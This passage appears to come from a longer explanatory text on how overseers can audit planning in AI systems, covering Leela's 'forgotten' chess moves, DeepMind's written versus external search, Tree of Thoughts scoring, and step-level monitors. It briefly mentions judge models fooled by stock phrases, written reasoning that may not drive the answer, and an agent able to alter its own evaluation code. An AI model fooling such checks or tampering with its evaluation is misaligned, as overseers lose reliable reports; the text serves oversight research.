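An overseer who finds a plan inside a network still can't tell from it what the network will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), found thousands of positions in which Leela's network reaches the winning move partway through its calculation and then outputs a different move.

They used the *logit lens*, which reads out a provisional answer at each layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed what remained to the policy head, which returned probabilities for the legal moves as if the network had stopped there. The provisional answers make sense as chess, and when those from different layers played each other in a tournament, playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 at the input to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

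In one puzzle, a queen capture on f1 gives check and forces mate on the next move. The network's final output instead favors moving the queen to c8, which loses.

| Where the policy is read out | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% |
| Layer 9 | 56.1% | 0.03% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* when the correct first move is the network's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required the network to give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50 percent once the moves before it had been played. That left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves.

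The forgotten moves have a lot in common. In 87.3 percent of the puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player is down material at some point compared with the start. Most of the correct moves are checks, captures or both. In 68.3 percent of cases, the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one.

The researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments and found no sign that the mechanism had failed. The follow-up's landing square was again unusually influential, and a probe predicted the follow-up with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. In the example above, cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced the correct move's remaining probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent.

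It is less clear how often look-ahead produced the intermediate answer. The team took puzzles in which they had detected look-ahead and the network ranked the correct move first at the second-to-last layer. When they cut the connection, the move lost first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all the head's other connections instead. Cutting a second, similar connection as well raised the figure to 44.4 percent. These figures are lower bounds because the information can travel by other paths, but in many of these puzzles a simple heuristic favoring checks and captures could also have ranked the correct move first.

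### Steering against safe play

What pushes the winning move down? To find out, the researchers borrowed measures of king safety, threats and similar features from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose evaluation function people wrote by hand. For a feature *c*, they calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

Δ*c*(layer) = Σ π(*m*) · [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)]

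Here π(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and the sum runs over all legal moves. Early and middle layers favored moves that threaten the opponent. Late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues call this a "safety prior", where "safety" means cautious chess play.

A correlation like that could be a coincidence, so they tested it by *steering*. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, they found the change in activations that would make the network focus more on reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way in layer 13, which recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the layer and the strength of the push on a different set of puzzles, so the result doesn't come from tuning to the puzzles being tested.

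On that other set, a general sample of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved without steering. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering must therefore do something besides undo the late change, so the 71.7 percent does not cleanly measure how much harm the safety prior does. The hand-written chess features are also stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and nobody has described how its layers implement the preference. Still, random pushes helped far less, and the features most directly about safe play had the largest effects.

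This partly answers the question of why KataGo's move B had a prior of 0.02 for no visible reason. For many sacrifices in Leela, the low prior seems to come from a general bias toward caution that outweighs what the network has computed about the particular position. The output doesn't show this, because a move that ranked low in every layer can end up with the same prior as one that ranked first until the last layer.

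### The value head's verdict

In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head estimates a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's choice. In the queen example, it estimates a 99.8 percent chance after the capture and a 0.3 percent chance after the move to c8. When the program plays from the policy alone, the output shows only the policy's preference.

However, the two heads are consistent about the same board. An appendix to the study shows that the value head also misses the win in the puzzle position itself, before any move. Its average estimated winning chance there is 21.6 percent on forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0 percent on solved ones. The 21.6 percent is close to the 23.0 percent obtained by averaging its estimates for the positions one move later, weighted by the policy's probability for each move. In effect, the estimate already includes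 the policy's mistake. After the correct move, the value head's average rises to 75.6 percent.

The network can therefore evaluate the position the winning move leads to, but only if someone gives it that position. An auditor could do that without a search tree, by making each legal move in turn and running the network on the result. This takes little compute, because there are typically 30 to 40 legal moves. Jenner and colleagues note that choosing moves this way also plays better chess than following the policy.

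Both heads are trained by the same standard, winning the game, and neither is rewarded for caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1 percent of the visits. Had these positions come up in training, the policy would have learned from the search to play the winning move. The leaning toward safety is best understood as a rough estimate that cautious moves turn out better, which holds in most games but fails in these puzzles.

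An overseer who only watched the program play could not have worked that out. They would see that it avoids sacrifices, but not whether this caution was part of its objective or an error in its estimates. The repair would be a different reward in the first case and more practice on the right positions in the second. The researchers could tell which it was because Leela's objective is public and they could rerun the training search.

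### Switching the search back on

The same appendices include results for Leela with its normal search. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine plays the correct first move. With a budget of one node, it plays the policy's top move. In the "second-to-last layer" rows, the priors come from that layer and the value head is unchanged.

| Puzzles | Source of the priors | 1 node | 8 nodes | 128 nodes | 2,048 nodes |
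|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100% | 99.98% | >99.99% | 100% |
| Solved | Second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The search recovers nearly all the forgotten moves because it tries them, and the value head usually scores the resulting position highly. A low prior delays their recovery but rarely prevents it. The last layer also clearly helps, since removing it would make the program fail almost a quarter of the puzzles it now solves without search.

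Search is good at correcting a bad prior when the values are sound, but much worse at correcting bad values. KataGo's value function misjudged positions with rings, so extra visits mostly repeated the error. Leela's few remaining failures look similar. The training search missed the solution in 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and in most of these the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost.

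The search also makes the conflict visible. A log of the queen puzzle would list the capture with a low prior and a value close to certain victory, so an auditor who sorted the moves by the gap between the two numbers would find it at once. Without the search, the auditor would have no search value to compare with each move's prior, and would need to use the logit lens or evaluate each move as described above.

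Sandmann and colleagues suspect that language models trained on final answers have a harder time overcoming their priors. Such a model samples complete chains of thought, and training strengthens the ones that end in a correct answer. If the model almost never writes the right first step, that step is rarely rewarded, and there is no value estimate to make the model reconsider it. They argue this by analogy and have not tested it on a language model.

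### Putting the network's knowledge into human terms

The experiments so far test for things people already have words for, such as a landing square or a threat to the king. McGrath and colleagues did the same on a larger scale with AlphaZero, training probes for concepts that chess players use, including those in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, and found many of them in the network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that this work left out the search and sequences of moves, and mostly looked for concepts people already had. Probing for known concepts such as king safety can't reveal an idea that no human player has had.

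Schut and colleagues searched for such ideas. They represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations and look for the direction with the fewest nonzero numbers that meets a set of conditions taken from AlphaZero's play. Because they use the search tree as well as the network, a concept can stand for a plan that takes several moves. They then keep only the concepts that are new and teachable. A concept counts as new only if it contains information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and as teachable only if another AI system that lacks the concept can learn it and use it in a task.

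In the last test, four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and were tested again. All four improved at finding the moves that AlphaZero would play, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. In one position, AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the queen's side, whereas most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue their attack on the king's side.

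This is encouraging because people could pick up some knowledge from a network that learned without any human games. But four players is a small sample, and choosing the same move as AlphaZero doesn't prove that a player has the same reason for it. The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in the activations, so it will miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated way.

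The grandmasters never received an explanation in words either. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that describing such concepts might require new language, and they avoided the problem by showing examples to people who are exceptionally good at generalizing from chess positions. An ordinary overseer shown the same examples would probably see a queen move to c1 without understanding the reason for the move.

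## DeepMind's board-game language model: the same search run outside and inside the model

Leela's look-ahead leaves no text, but a language model can write out its search. Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to do this for board games, and also ran the same model under an external search program. This is close to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of record, although the external program uses MCTS and the written search uses minimax, a simpler method.

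### One model in three roles

The multi-action-value model, or MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same architecture as Google's Gemini models. It learned only from text about games, so it can't explain a move in words. AlphaZero needs program code to apply the rules of the game, but MAV can apply them itself, and it also supplies the policy and the value function. Given a position and a move, it writes the new position, lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and names the best one.

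One training example comes from a game Bobby Fischer played in 1961. The input is a position and White's next move, a pawn advance to e6. The target output contains the new board, five possible replies with their values, Black's best reply and the board after it. Each value is one of 64 levels between a certain loss and a certain win. The best reply, a pawn move to f5, is at level 33, and the other four are at level 28 or 29.

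MAV tracks the board very reliably. Its predicted boards were correct 100.0 percent of the time on positions from Lichess puzzles (to the nearest tenth) and 99.6 percent of the time on randomly generated boards that would never come up in normal play. Its training data contained almost none of the positions it reached between moves 20 and 50 of its test games, so it was not simply recalling games.

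### The search outside the model

The external program grows its tree with the same kind of selection rule as KataGo, but computes its priors from MAV's values. The five moves with the highest values share 95 percent of the prior, weighted toward the best, and the program spreads the other 5 percent evenly over all legal moves. If there are 35 legal moves, one outside the top five starts with a prior of about 0.0014, lower than the 0.02 of KataGo's move B. But here an auditor can see exactly how the low prior was computed, and only the value behind it remains unexplained.

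When a simulation reaches an untried move, the program gives MAV that move and the position before it. MAV returns the new position, its legal moves and their values, and the program uses the highest value as the new position's value.

| Version | Estimated chess Elo | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| MAV without search | 2923 | – |
| MAV with 100 simulations | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| MAV with 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 12 minutes |

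Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings with search are not accurate. They anchored the scale to Stockfish's ratings in blitz chess, and a program that needs 12 minutes per move is too slow for blitz. Stockfish had two seconds per move in their tournament. The order of the three versions is more trustworthy than their exact ratings, because all three played in the same pool of opponents.

### The search written as text

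In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already taught a language model to write out its search in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 42 from 3, 5 and 9, for example, a player might try 3 × 5 = 15, see that adding or subtracting 9 doesn't give 42, start over and find (5 + 9) × 3. The researchers wrote each search of this kind as a single string, dead ends included, and trained a model from scratch on these strings. Its search accuracy was 25 percent higher than that of models trained only on the best path. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), only 57 percent of the 500,000 training examples reached a correct solution.

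The idea of writing a search as text predates the work of Gandhi and colleagues. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the idea with a path-finding algorithm in a maze and treats Countdown as a more realistic test of it. An exhaustive search written as text may be longer than a language model can handle at once. Stream of Search therefore used shortcuts that produced shorter searches but solved fewer problems, as *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains.

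Schultz and colleagues applied the method to chess. They used Stockfish to score positions, expanded the top five moves into trees up to three levels deep, and turned the trees into text. Even here, they had to leave out the largest trees. They then continued MAV's training on a mixture of 60 percent ordinary examples and 40 percent written searches. The resulting model works through a position in a single pass of writing:

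1. The prompt gives the position, the depth of the search and its breadth, which is how many moves to explore at each point.
2. The model lists the legal moves with their values, as MAV normally does.
3. It takes the best few moves, writes the position after each one and values the opponent's replies, finishing one branch before starting the next.
4. It carries the values back up by minimax, which assumes that each player will choose their own best move.
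5. It writes its final choice.

In the paper's example, the model at first gives its highest value to moving the queen to d6. It then searches with a breadth of three and a depth of one, meaning it explores its top three moves one step further, and switches to capturing on g6 with the queen, the only winning move. The table uses invented figures to show how minimax can produce such a switch.

| Move | First value | Opponent's chance after the best reply | Value after the search |
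|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to d6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Queen takes g6 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A third move | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

MAV played better with larger trees, up to the largest setting tested, a breadth of four and a depth of two. Such a tree has at most 21 positions, so a chess player with a program to draw the boards could check all of them, which would not be practical with 2,000 simulations. However, the written tree can leave out the model's uncertainty. In one position, MAV spread its prediction for a bishop sacrifice over low, even and high chances of winning. The external program can average over that spread, but a reader of the text sees only one of these levels for each move.

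### What program code guarantees

Program code carries out every step of the external search, including backing up values, so MAV cannot skip a step. MAV can still put a wrong position into the tree. If its output breaks the required format, the program assigns it a value of minus infinity and the search avoids that branch, but a wrong board in the right format would pass. At the error rate for the randomly generated boards, a search with 2,000 simulations would store about eight wrong positions, although ordinary positions should produce far fewer.

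One way to close this gap is to have the language model write a game's rules as a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a model writes Python code that lists the legal moves and computes each new position, and a search algorithm runs on that code. An auditor can test the code once instead of checking every board.

No program enforces the search procedure in the written version. Schultz and colleagues found that the model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 positions. But a tree with the right number of branches can still contain a miscopied value or end in a move that its own scores don't support. An auditor could catch both errors by recalculating the minimax values from the text, which would take very little computing power.

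Even if the final move always agreed with the scores, the model might not have used them. It could have chosen the capture through hidden look-ahead like Leela's and written a matching tree. Testing this would require editing the text before the model writes its move, for instance by changing the opponent's 0.10 in the table to 0.95, and checking whether the model still captures on g6. Schultz and colleagues report no such test, so their study leaves open whether the final move depends on the written tree.

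Schultz and colleagues have indirect evidence that the tree matters, since the model changed its choice in the example and played better with bigger trees. But longer text also gives a model more computation, and they cite research in which meaningless filler text improved performance on some problems. The training gives some reason to expect that the tree matters, because the model practiced on searches in which the scores and moves were consistent with each other. That reason doesn't apply to models that learned to reason from outcome rewards, and *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) finds that language models can write a deep search and still choose as if they had looked only one move ahead.

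### When the answer doesn't follow from the search

A model can also find the solution in its written search and then fail to report it. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, measured how often this happens and found a simple change that makes it rarer.

When a search goes back to an earlier state, the text may not show which state the next step starts from. In one training example, an agent on a grid moves up twice, from (7,6) to (6,6) and then to (5,6), where a wall blocks the way left. The next successful step is a move left to (6,5). That move starts from (6,6), but the text doesn't mention this, so the model has to infer it. To solve this, Kang and colleagues gave every state a number and began each step with the number of the state it starts from, which they call a *parent pointer*.

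They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the same searches with and without the pointers. The tasks were rearranging stacks of blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and solving Sokoban puzzles with two boxes. The model first learned to imitate searches by a conventional algorithm and was then trained with reinforcement learning. It received a reward only if both its written search and its final plan were valid. Unlike under a pure outcome reward, a correct plan earned nothing if the search contained an illegal step. A penalty for long searches could take away up to half of the reward.

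For comparison, an external program ran a search using the same language model, trained separately for this purpose. The model scored one possible move at a time without seeing the rest of the search. Each cell shows the share of puzzles solved and the average number of search steps.

| Task | Written, no pointers | Written, with pointers | External program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 97.3%, 8.3 steps | 100%, 7.3 steps | 99.8%, 8.6 steps |
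| Grid | 94.9%, 14.8 steps | 100%, 14.3 steps | 100%, 17.0 steps |
| Sokoban | 85.9%, 63.5 steps | 89.6%, 52.8 steps | 99.1%, 64.1 steps |

Without pointers, the model solved fewer puzzles than the external program in every task, even though it had access to the whole search so far. In 71 percent of the Sokoban puzzles it failed, the states it had visited already contained a route to the solution, but it wrote down a wrong plan at the end. This happened in about one in ten of all the Sokoban puzzles without pointers, and about one in twenty with them. The external program can't make this mistake, because it reads the plan directly off the tree.

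Pointers also let a program check the search while the model is writing it. To tell whether a push in Sokoban is legal, the program needs the push's starting point, which only the version with pointers records. When Kang and colleagues blocked illegal moves this way, the model solved 98.9 percent of the Sokoban puzzles in an average of 54.7 steps. It was nearly as accurate as the external program and needed fewer steps.

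For an overseer, this checking may matter more than the gain in performance. It restores part of what is lost when a search moves from program code into text, and it adds only one number to each step. But Kang and colleagues tested only one small model, on puzzles with exact rules and a fully visible board. They caution that open-ended reasoning would need further design work, and it is hard to see how a program could decide whether a step in, say, a legal argument is valid.

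### Where MAV's values came from

Unlike AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, MAV learned to reproduce the judgments of other programs. For chess, Schultz and colleagues had Stockfish analyze each position, usually for one second, and converted its score into a chance of winning:

Win % = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 · *c*)) − 1)

Here *c* is Stockfish's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of one pawn converts to a 59 percent chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns to 75 percent. A solver supplied the values for Connect Four, and another game engine supplied them for Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board.

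The standard is still to win, but MAV's estimates copy an engine's, including any systematic errors. This greatly helps an auditor, who can run Stockfish on any position in either kind of record and compare its score with MAV's.

The labels also barely distinguish between moves when a player is far ahead, because many of them have a winning chance near 100 percent. A model may then shuffle its pieces instead of finishing the game. Schultz and colleagues fixed this in MAV by adding a separate label for the move that Stockfish would play. Their written searches had no examples of the quickest wins, so the internal version sometimes still played aimlessly. They therefore stopped its test games once either side was about 12 pawns ahead, which is another reason not to compare its ratings directly with those of the external version.

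In chess, a gap like this is easy to notice, and an engine can supply the missing label. Schultz and colleagues say that designing good value functions for general conversation remains an open question. Both versions of their search need a score for every position, and there is no equivalent of Stockfish to score billions of possible replies to a person asking for advice.

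## Tree of Thoughts: explicit search over sentences that a language model scores

A language model can score its own partial solutions when no engine like Stockfish can supply the scores. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses such scores to guide a search run by an ordinary program. In the paper's main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 both suggested the steps and judged them, serving as policy and value function without extra training. Every node in the resulting tree is text that a person can read.

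The method has four parts:

1. Splitting the problem into *thoughts*, which are pieces of text that each make one step of progress. A thought should be short enough for the model to write several good alternatives, but long enough for it to judge whether the step helps.
2. Generating thoughts. The program can draw independent samples, which works well when each thought is a paragraph, or ask for a list of options in one reply, which avoids duplicates when thoughts are short.
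3. Scoring states. A state is the problem plus the thoughts so far. The model either rates each state separately or compares several and votes for the best.
4. Searching. Breadth-first search extends every surviving state by one step, scores the results and keeps the best few. Depth-first search follows the most promising state until it finishes or the score drops too low, then backs up and tries another.

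### Making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and must use each number once. One solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is:

13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6
4 × 6 = 24

Each equation is one thought. GPT-4 lists possible next equations. Given a second prompt, it then judges whether the remaining numbers can reach 24 and must answer "sure", "likely" or "impossible". A notebook on Wolfram Cloud that reimplements the method includes this second prompt with eight worked examples, five of which appear here in shortened form.

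| Numbers left | Working shown to the model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14 | 10 + 14 = 24 | sure |
| 4, 4, 10 | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 | sure |
| 5, 7, 8 | Two attempts give 20 and 21, "within a reasonable range" | likely |
| 5, 6, 6 | Two attempts give 17 and 6, with the same remark | likely |
| 1, 3, 3 | Two attempts give 9 and 12, "all too small" | impossible |

The middle label is imprecise. The prompt gives it both to 5, 6 and 6, which can make 24 (5 × 6 − 6), and to 5, 7 and 8, which cannot.

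The program then turns the labels into numbers. In the notebook, "sure" is worth 20, "likely" 1 and "impossible" 0.1, and the program adds up three samples for each state. Yao and colleagues also took three samples, and kept the five best states after each step. The weights can decide which states survive. A state with one "sure" and two "impossible" labels scores 20.2, while a state with three "likely" labels scores 3. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) gives 2, 1 and 0 as example weights, and with those the second state would rank higher, 3 to 2. An auditor can at least read the weights in the code and rerun the ranking with different ones.

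### A wrong "impossible"

This puzzle has four good first steps: 13 − 9, 13 − 10, 10 − 4 and 9 + 10. If the model wrongly rejects 4, 4 and 10, the search can still succeed by another route. But unless the player uses negative numbers, every route then passes through the pair 4 and 6. Suppose the model gets that pair wrong. The labels in this log are invented:

| Numbers left | Labels | Score | Kept? |
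|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 12 | likely, likely, likely | 3.0 | Yes |
| 8, 10 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.1 | Yes |
| 10, 16 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.1 | Yes |
| 7, 9 | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.2 | Yes |
| 4, 14 | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.2 | Yes |
| 4, 6 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.3 | No |

None of the five pairs the program kept can make 24, and this kind of search never returns to a state it has dropped. Yet the log looks fine. The scores add up, the program kept the five highest, and a real run would also show some working under each label.

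GPT-4 would rarely miss 4 × 6, and in this setup it would have to repeat the mistake across samples. It did make a similar mistake in the Wolfram notebook, in a chain of thought without a search. It reached 4, 4 and 10, calculated 4 × 4 + 10 = 26 and wrote that the puzzle seemed to have no solution.

### What the program guarantees

In Sharon's description, as in the external chess search, the program manages the tree and the language model only answers separate requests. The log is therefore a reliable record of which states the program kept, in what order and with what scores.

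The program does not check whether a node's equation is correct, whether the listed numbers are the ones left, or whether the label is right. In the notebook's run on 4, 5, 6 and 10, the first path in the final list had only the number 12 left, but the model's next step was 2 × 12 = 24, which used a 2 that was no longer available. The model then gave the numbers left as 8, 8 and 24, apparently copying the eights from an example in the prompt. A correct solution, 5 × (10 − 4) − 6, was second in the list.

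Unlike KataGo's network, GPT-4 writes some working before it gives a score, which makes the tree much easier to read. Yao and colleagues argue that this readable reasoning makes the model's decisions more interpretable. But the notebook's program reads only the last line, which should contain the label. The search would proceed the same way if the working were wrong or had nothing to do with the label. If the last line isn't one of the three labels, the program gives the state a score of 0, which is lower than the score for "impossible".

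The gaps in the tree can also change between runs. For the numbers 4, 5, 6 and 10, GPT-4 listed nine of the 36 possible first steps. Because GPT-4 samples its replies, another run could list different steps.

In this puzzle, an auditor can use a short program to check every equation and try every combination of the numbers left, without trusting the model. The program would catch the bad label for 4 and 6.

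### Results with GPT-4

Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in May 2023, so the results are history and not a guide to current models.

| Task | Measure | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Puzzles solved | 7.3% | 4.0% | 74% |
| Creative writing | Coherence, scored 1 to 10 by GPT-4 | 6.19 | 6.93 | 7.56 |
| Mini crosswords | Words correct | 14% | 15.6% | 60% |

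The 100 number puzzles were fairly hard. About 60 percent of the chains of thought had already failed after the first equation, and a chain that never backs up can't recover from that. The search cost $0.74 per puzzle. For $0.47, GPT-4 could write 100 separate chains of thought, and at least one was correct for 49 percent of the puzzles. The tree search's advantage therefore didn't come only from making more attempts.

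In the crosswords, the search missed real solutions because GPT-4 wrongly labeled some clues "impossible". Each puzzle had a five-by-five grid and ten clues. The program used depth-first search and abandoned a partly filled grid as soon as GPT-4 judged any remaining clue impossible to fill, so one wrong judgment could discard a correct grid. GPT-4 sometimes made this mistake even on solved grids, because it didn't know a rare word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a typing error.

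With this pruning, the system solved four of the 20 crosswords. Without it, the search also found four complete solutions, three of them to puzzles that the pruned search could not solve within 100 steps. But the system submitted only one of the four, and its share of correct words fell to 41.5 percent. Pruning therefore helped overall, even though it discarded some solutions.

### When the model's taste is the standard

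In the writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. It wrote five plans and voted five times on which was best. It then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. The voting prompt gave the criterion "most promising for the instruction" but no description of what would make a passage good.

The goal of the puzzle was to reach 24, a standard independent of the model, so arithmetic could correct GPT-4's estimate. Here both the standard and the estimate come from GPT-4, and an overseer can't separate them. If GPT-4's votes are biased toward longer plans, all five may go to the longest one, and the log will show a unanimous decision.

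GPT-4 also produced the coherence scores. Its scores varied little when it scored the same passage several times, but consistent scores can still be biased. In a blind comparison, which is a better check, some of the authors judged 100 pairs of passages. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain of thought's in 21, and found 38 about equally coherent. This supports the method, although the judges were evaluating their own work. It is also unclear whether the task needed a tree. When GPT-4 wrote a passage directly and then revised it up to five times, the average score was 7.67, slightly above the tree's 7.56.

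### How good the scorer has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to be worthwhile. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for math problems, and a second model scored them by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the code was correct. The baseline was *re-ranking*, which means writing several complete programs and choosing the one with the highest score.

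The researchers first simulated scorers of different quality by starting from the true score and inverting it in a chosen share of cases. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was right 80 percent of the time or less, and began to do better at about 90 percent. Most real scorers were less accurate than that. Given one correct and one incorrect database query, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76 percent of the time. It reached 93.8 percent on the math problems, but the researchers didn't use it in the full searches because of its cost.

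GPT-3.5-Turbo became much more accurate when it was given information about whether a query ran and what it returned. The next table gives the share of queries that returned the right result on Spider, a standard test set. With no scoring, CodeLlama got 62.3 percent.

| Scorer | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with execution results | 67.0% | 66.0% |
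| Perfect scorer (simulated) | 71.0% | 76.2% |

A poor scorer gave worse results than no scorer. When a wrong partial program got a high score, the search explored hardly anything else. Tree search was also at least ten times slower than re-ranking.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. They found that the model proposing the steps matters more than the one scoring them. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters were about equally good scorers in the Game of 24, but the larger one proposed much better steps. Yao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they swapped the models in their system:

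| | GPT-3.5 scores | GPT-4 scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 proposes | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-4 proposes | 64% | 74% |

Better proposals added more than 40 points, and better scoring added 10 to 12. The two studies can be reconciled, because when Chen, Wang and colleagues simulated scorers of different accuracy, success also rose with accuracy. They argue that a larger model is not necessarily a more accurate scorer. The difference between proposing and scoring matters to an overseer because the log contains bad scores, which someone can check, but not the good steps that the model never proposed.

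Newer scorers still accept some incorrect answers and reject some correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews models that judge complete answers. On one set of math problems, a language model accepted 33.6 percent of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. In another test, a specially trained scorer accepted 2.0 percent of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. As a rough illustration, if a scorer independently rejected 16.2 percent of good states at each step, a three-step solution would have a 59 percent chance (0.838³) of surviving. Keeping several states at each step reduces this risk.

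Wrongly accepted answers are a different problem, because a search looks for high scores and will tend to find whatever the scorer overrates. *Checking the Checkers* reports that some judges are easy to fool. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the share of wrong answers that Llama-3-70B accepted to an average of 80.6 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1.

One response is to train a dedicated scorer on people's judgments of individual steps, as OpenAI did with PRM800K. DeepSeek dropped tree search while developing its R1 model partly because a good enough scorer was hard to train.

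### Branching only where it seems necessary

If most steps are routine, a search wastes effort by exploring alternatives to all of them. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a check before each branching point. One version asks a model whether the step needs alternatives. The other samples several next steps and continues without branching if at least half of them agree.

The first version cut generated text, model calls and running time by 75 to 85 percent on two sets of math problems, with little or no loss of accuracy. The second usually saved nearly as much, but was unstable in a few of the 14 setups. Both depended on the quality of the model making the judgment, and small models did considerably worse.

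The saving leaves less information in the record. Where the system doesn't branch, the overseer sees a single line of text with no alternatives, and the program may not score those steps at all. The overseer also has to check the model's judgment about where to branch. If four of five samples contain the same mistake, their agreement is 0.8 and the system continues without branching, even though an overseer may particularly want to see alternatives at that step.

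### Where current search agents get their scores

Li tested the method on three tree-search systems. In Tree of Thoughts and RAP, a prompted language model rates the steps. ReST-MCTS* instead uses a separately trained process reward model.

When an agent can run experiments, testing an idea is better than having a language model score it. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes an agent for machine-learning research whose search tree consists of experiments. At each step, the agent picks an earlier experiment to build on, states a hypothesis and writes code to test it. An evaluator runs the code in an isolated environment and returns the logs and a score on a metric fixed in advance. If the code fails, the agent gets the error messages instead.

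These scores are measurements, so an auditor can rerun the code and check whether it gives the same result. The standard is also explicit, although whoever chose the metric may have left out something important. Because the agent's workspace contains the evaluation code, an auditor should confirm that the agent couldn't change it.

### SCOPE: locating the error in a chain of symbols

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) restricts the language model much further. The system proves mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check proofs. At each step, the model picks an *operator*, such as "subtract a square term", from a fixed list of 194 and chooses the operator's arguments, but writes no text. A separate engine does the calculation exactly and returns the new state. A program then uses templates to turn the finished chain of steps into a proof, which Lean checks.

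SCOPE always takes the most probable operator and never backtracks, so its record is a chain, not a tree. But the record also includes the probabilities behind each choice and the exact state after it, and the chosen operators determine the proof. The record therefore shows faithfully how the system built the proof, but not why the network preferred one operator to another.

In one type of problem, the system subtracts squares from an expression until only a constant is left, to show that the expression can't be negative. The last step must classify that constant as zero, one of six square numbers from 4 to 49, or something else. In a worked example, five steps subtract squares and leave 28, so the right choice is "something else".

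An early version proved 117 of 218 test statements. Zhou and Li located the first error in each of the 101 failures, always in the last step. The model had given 55 of these wrong choices a probability of 0.9 or more, so an overseer who reviewed only the choices below 0.9 would have missed over half of the errors.

The saved states pointed to an outdated input as the cause. The right choice depended on the remaining constant, but the model was receiving its value from the previous step. After Zhou and Li retrained the model with the current value, the system proved 191 statements. The model made 12 of the 27 remaining errors with a probability of at least 0.9. Training the original version to put more weight on the last step reduced the number of proofs to 110.

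At the step where things went wrong, the entropy of the model's choices, a standard measure of uncertainty, was about seven times as high in failed problems as in successful ones, even though its top choice still had a probability of 0.918. A monitor might therefore work better if it compared the uncertainty with what is normal for that step instead of using a fixed cutoff.

Lean rejects an invalid proof however confident the model was, so these errors made SCOPE miss proofs but didn't produce false theorems. The vaccine van's dispatch system has no such check before the van leaves. SCOPE also works only where someone has defined the legal steps in advance. When Zhou and Li tried it on a public library of 132,378 usable Lean problems, its operators could represent only 36 percent of them, even after the set had been extended to 220.

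## PRM800K and process supervision: people judge each step

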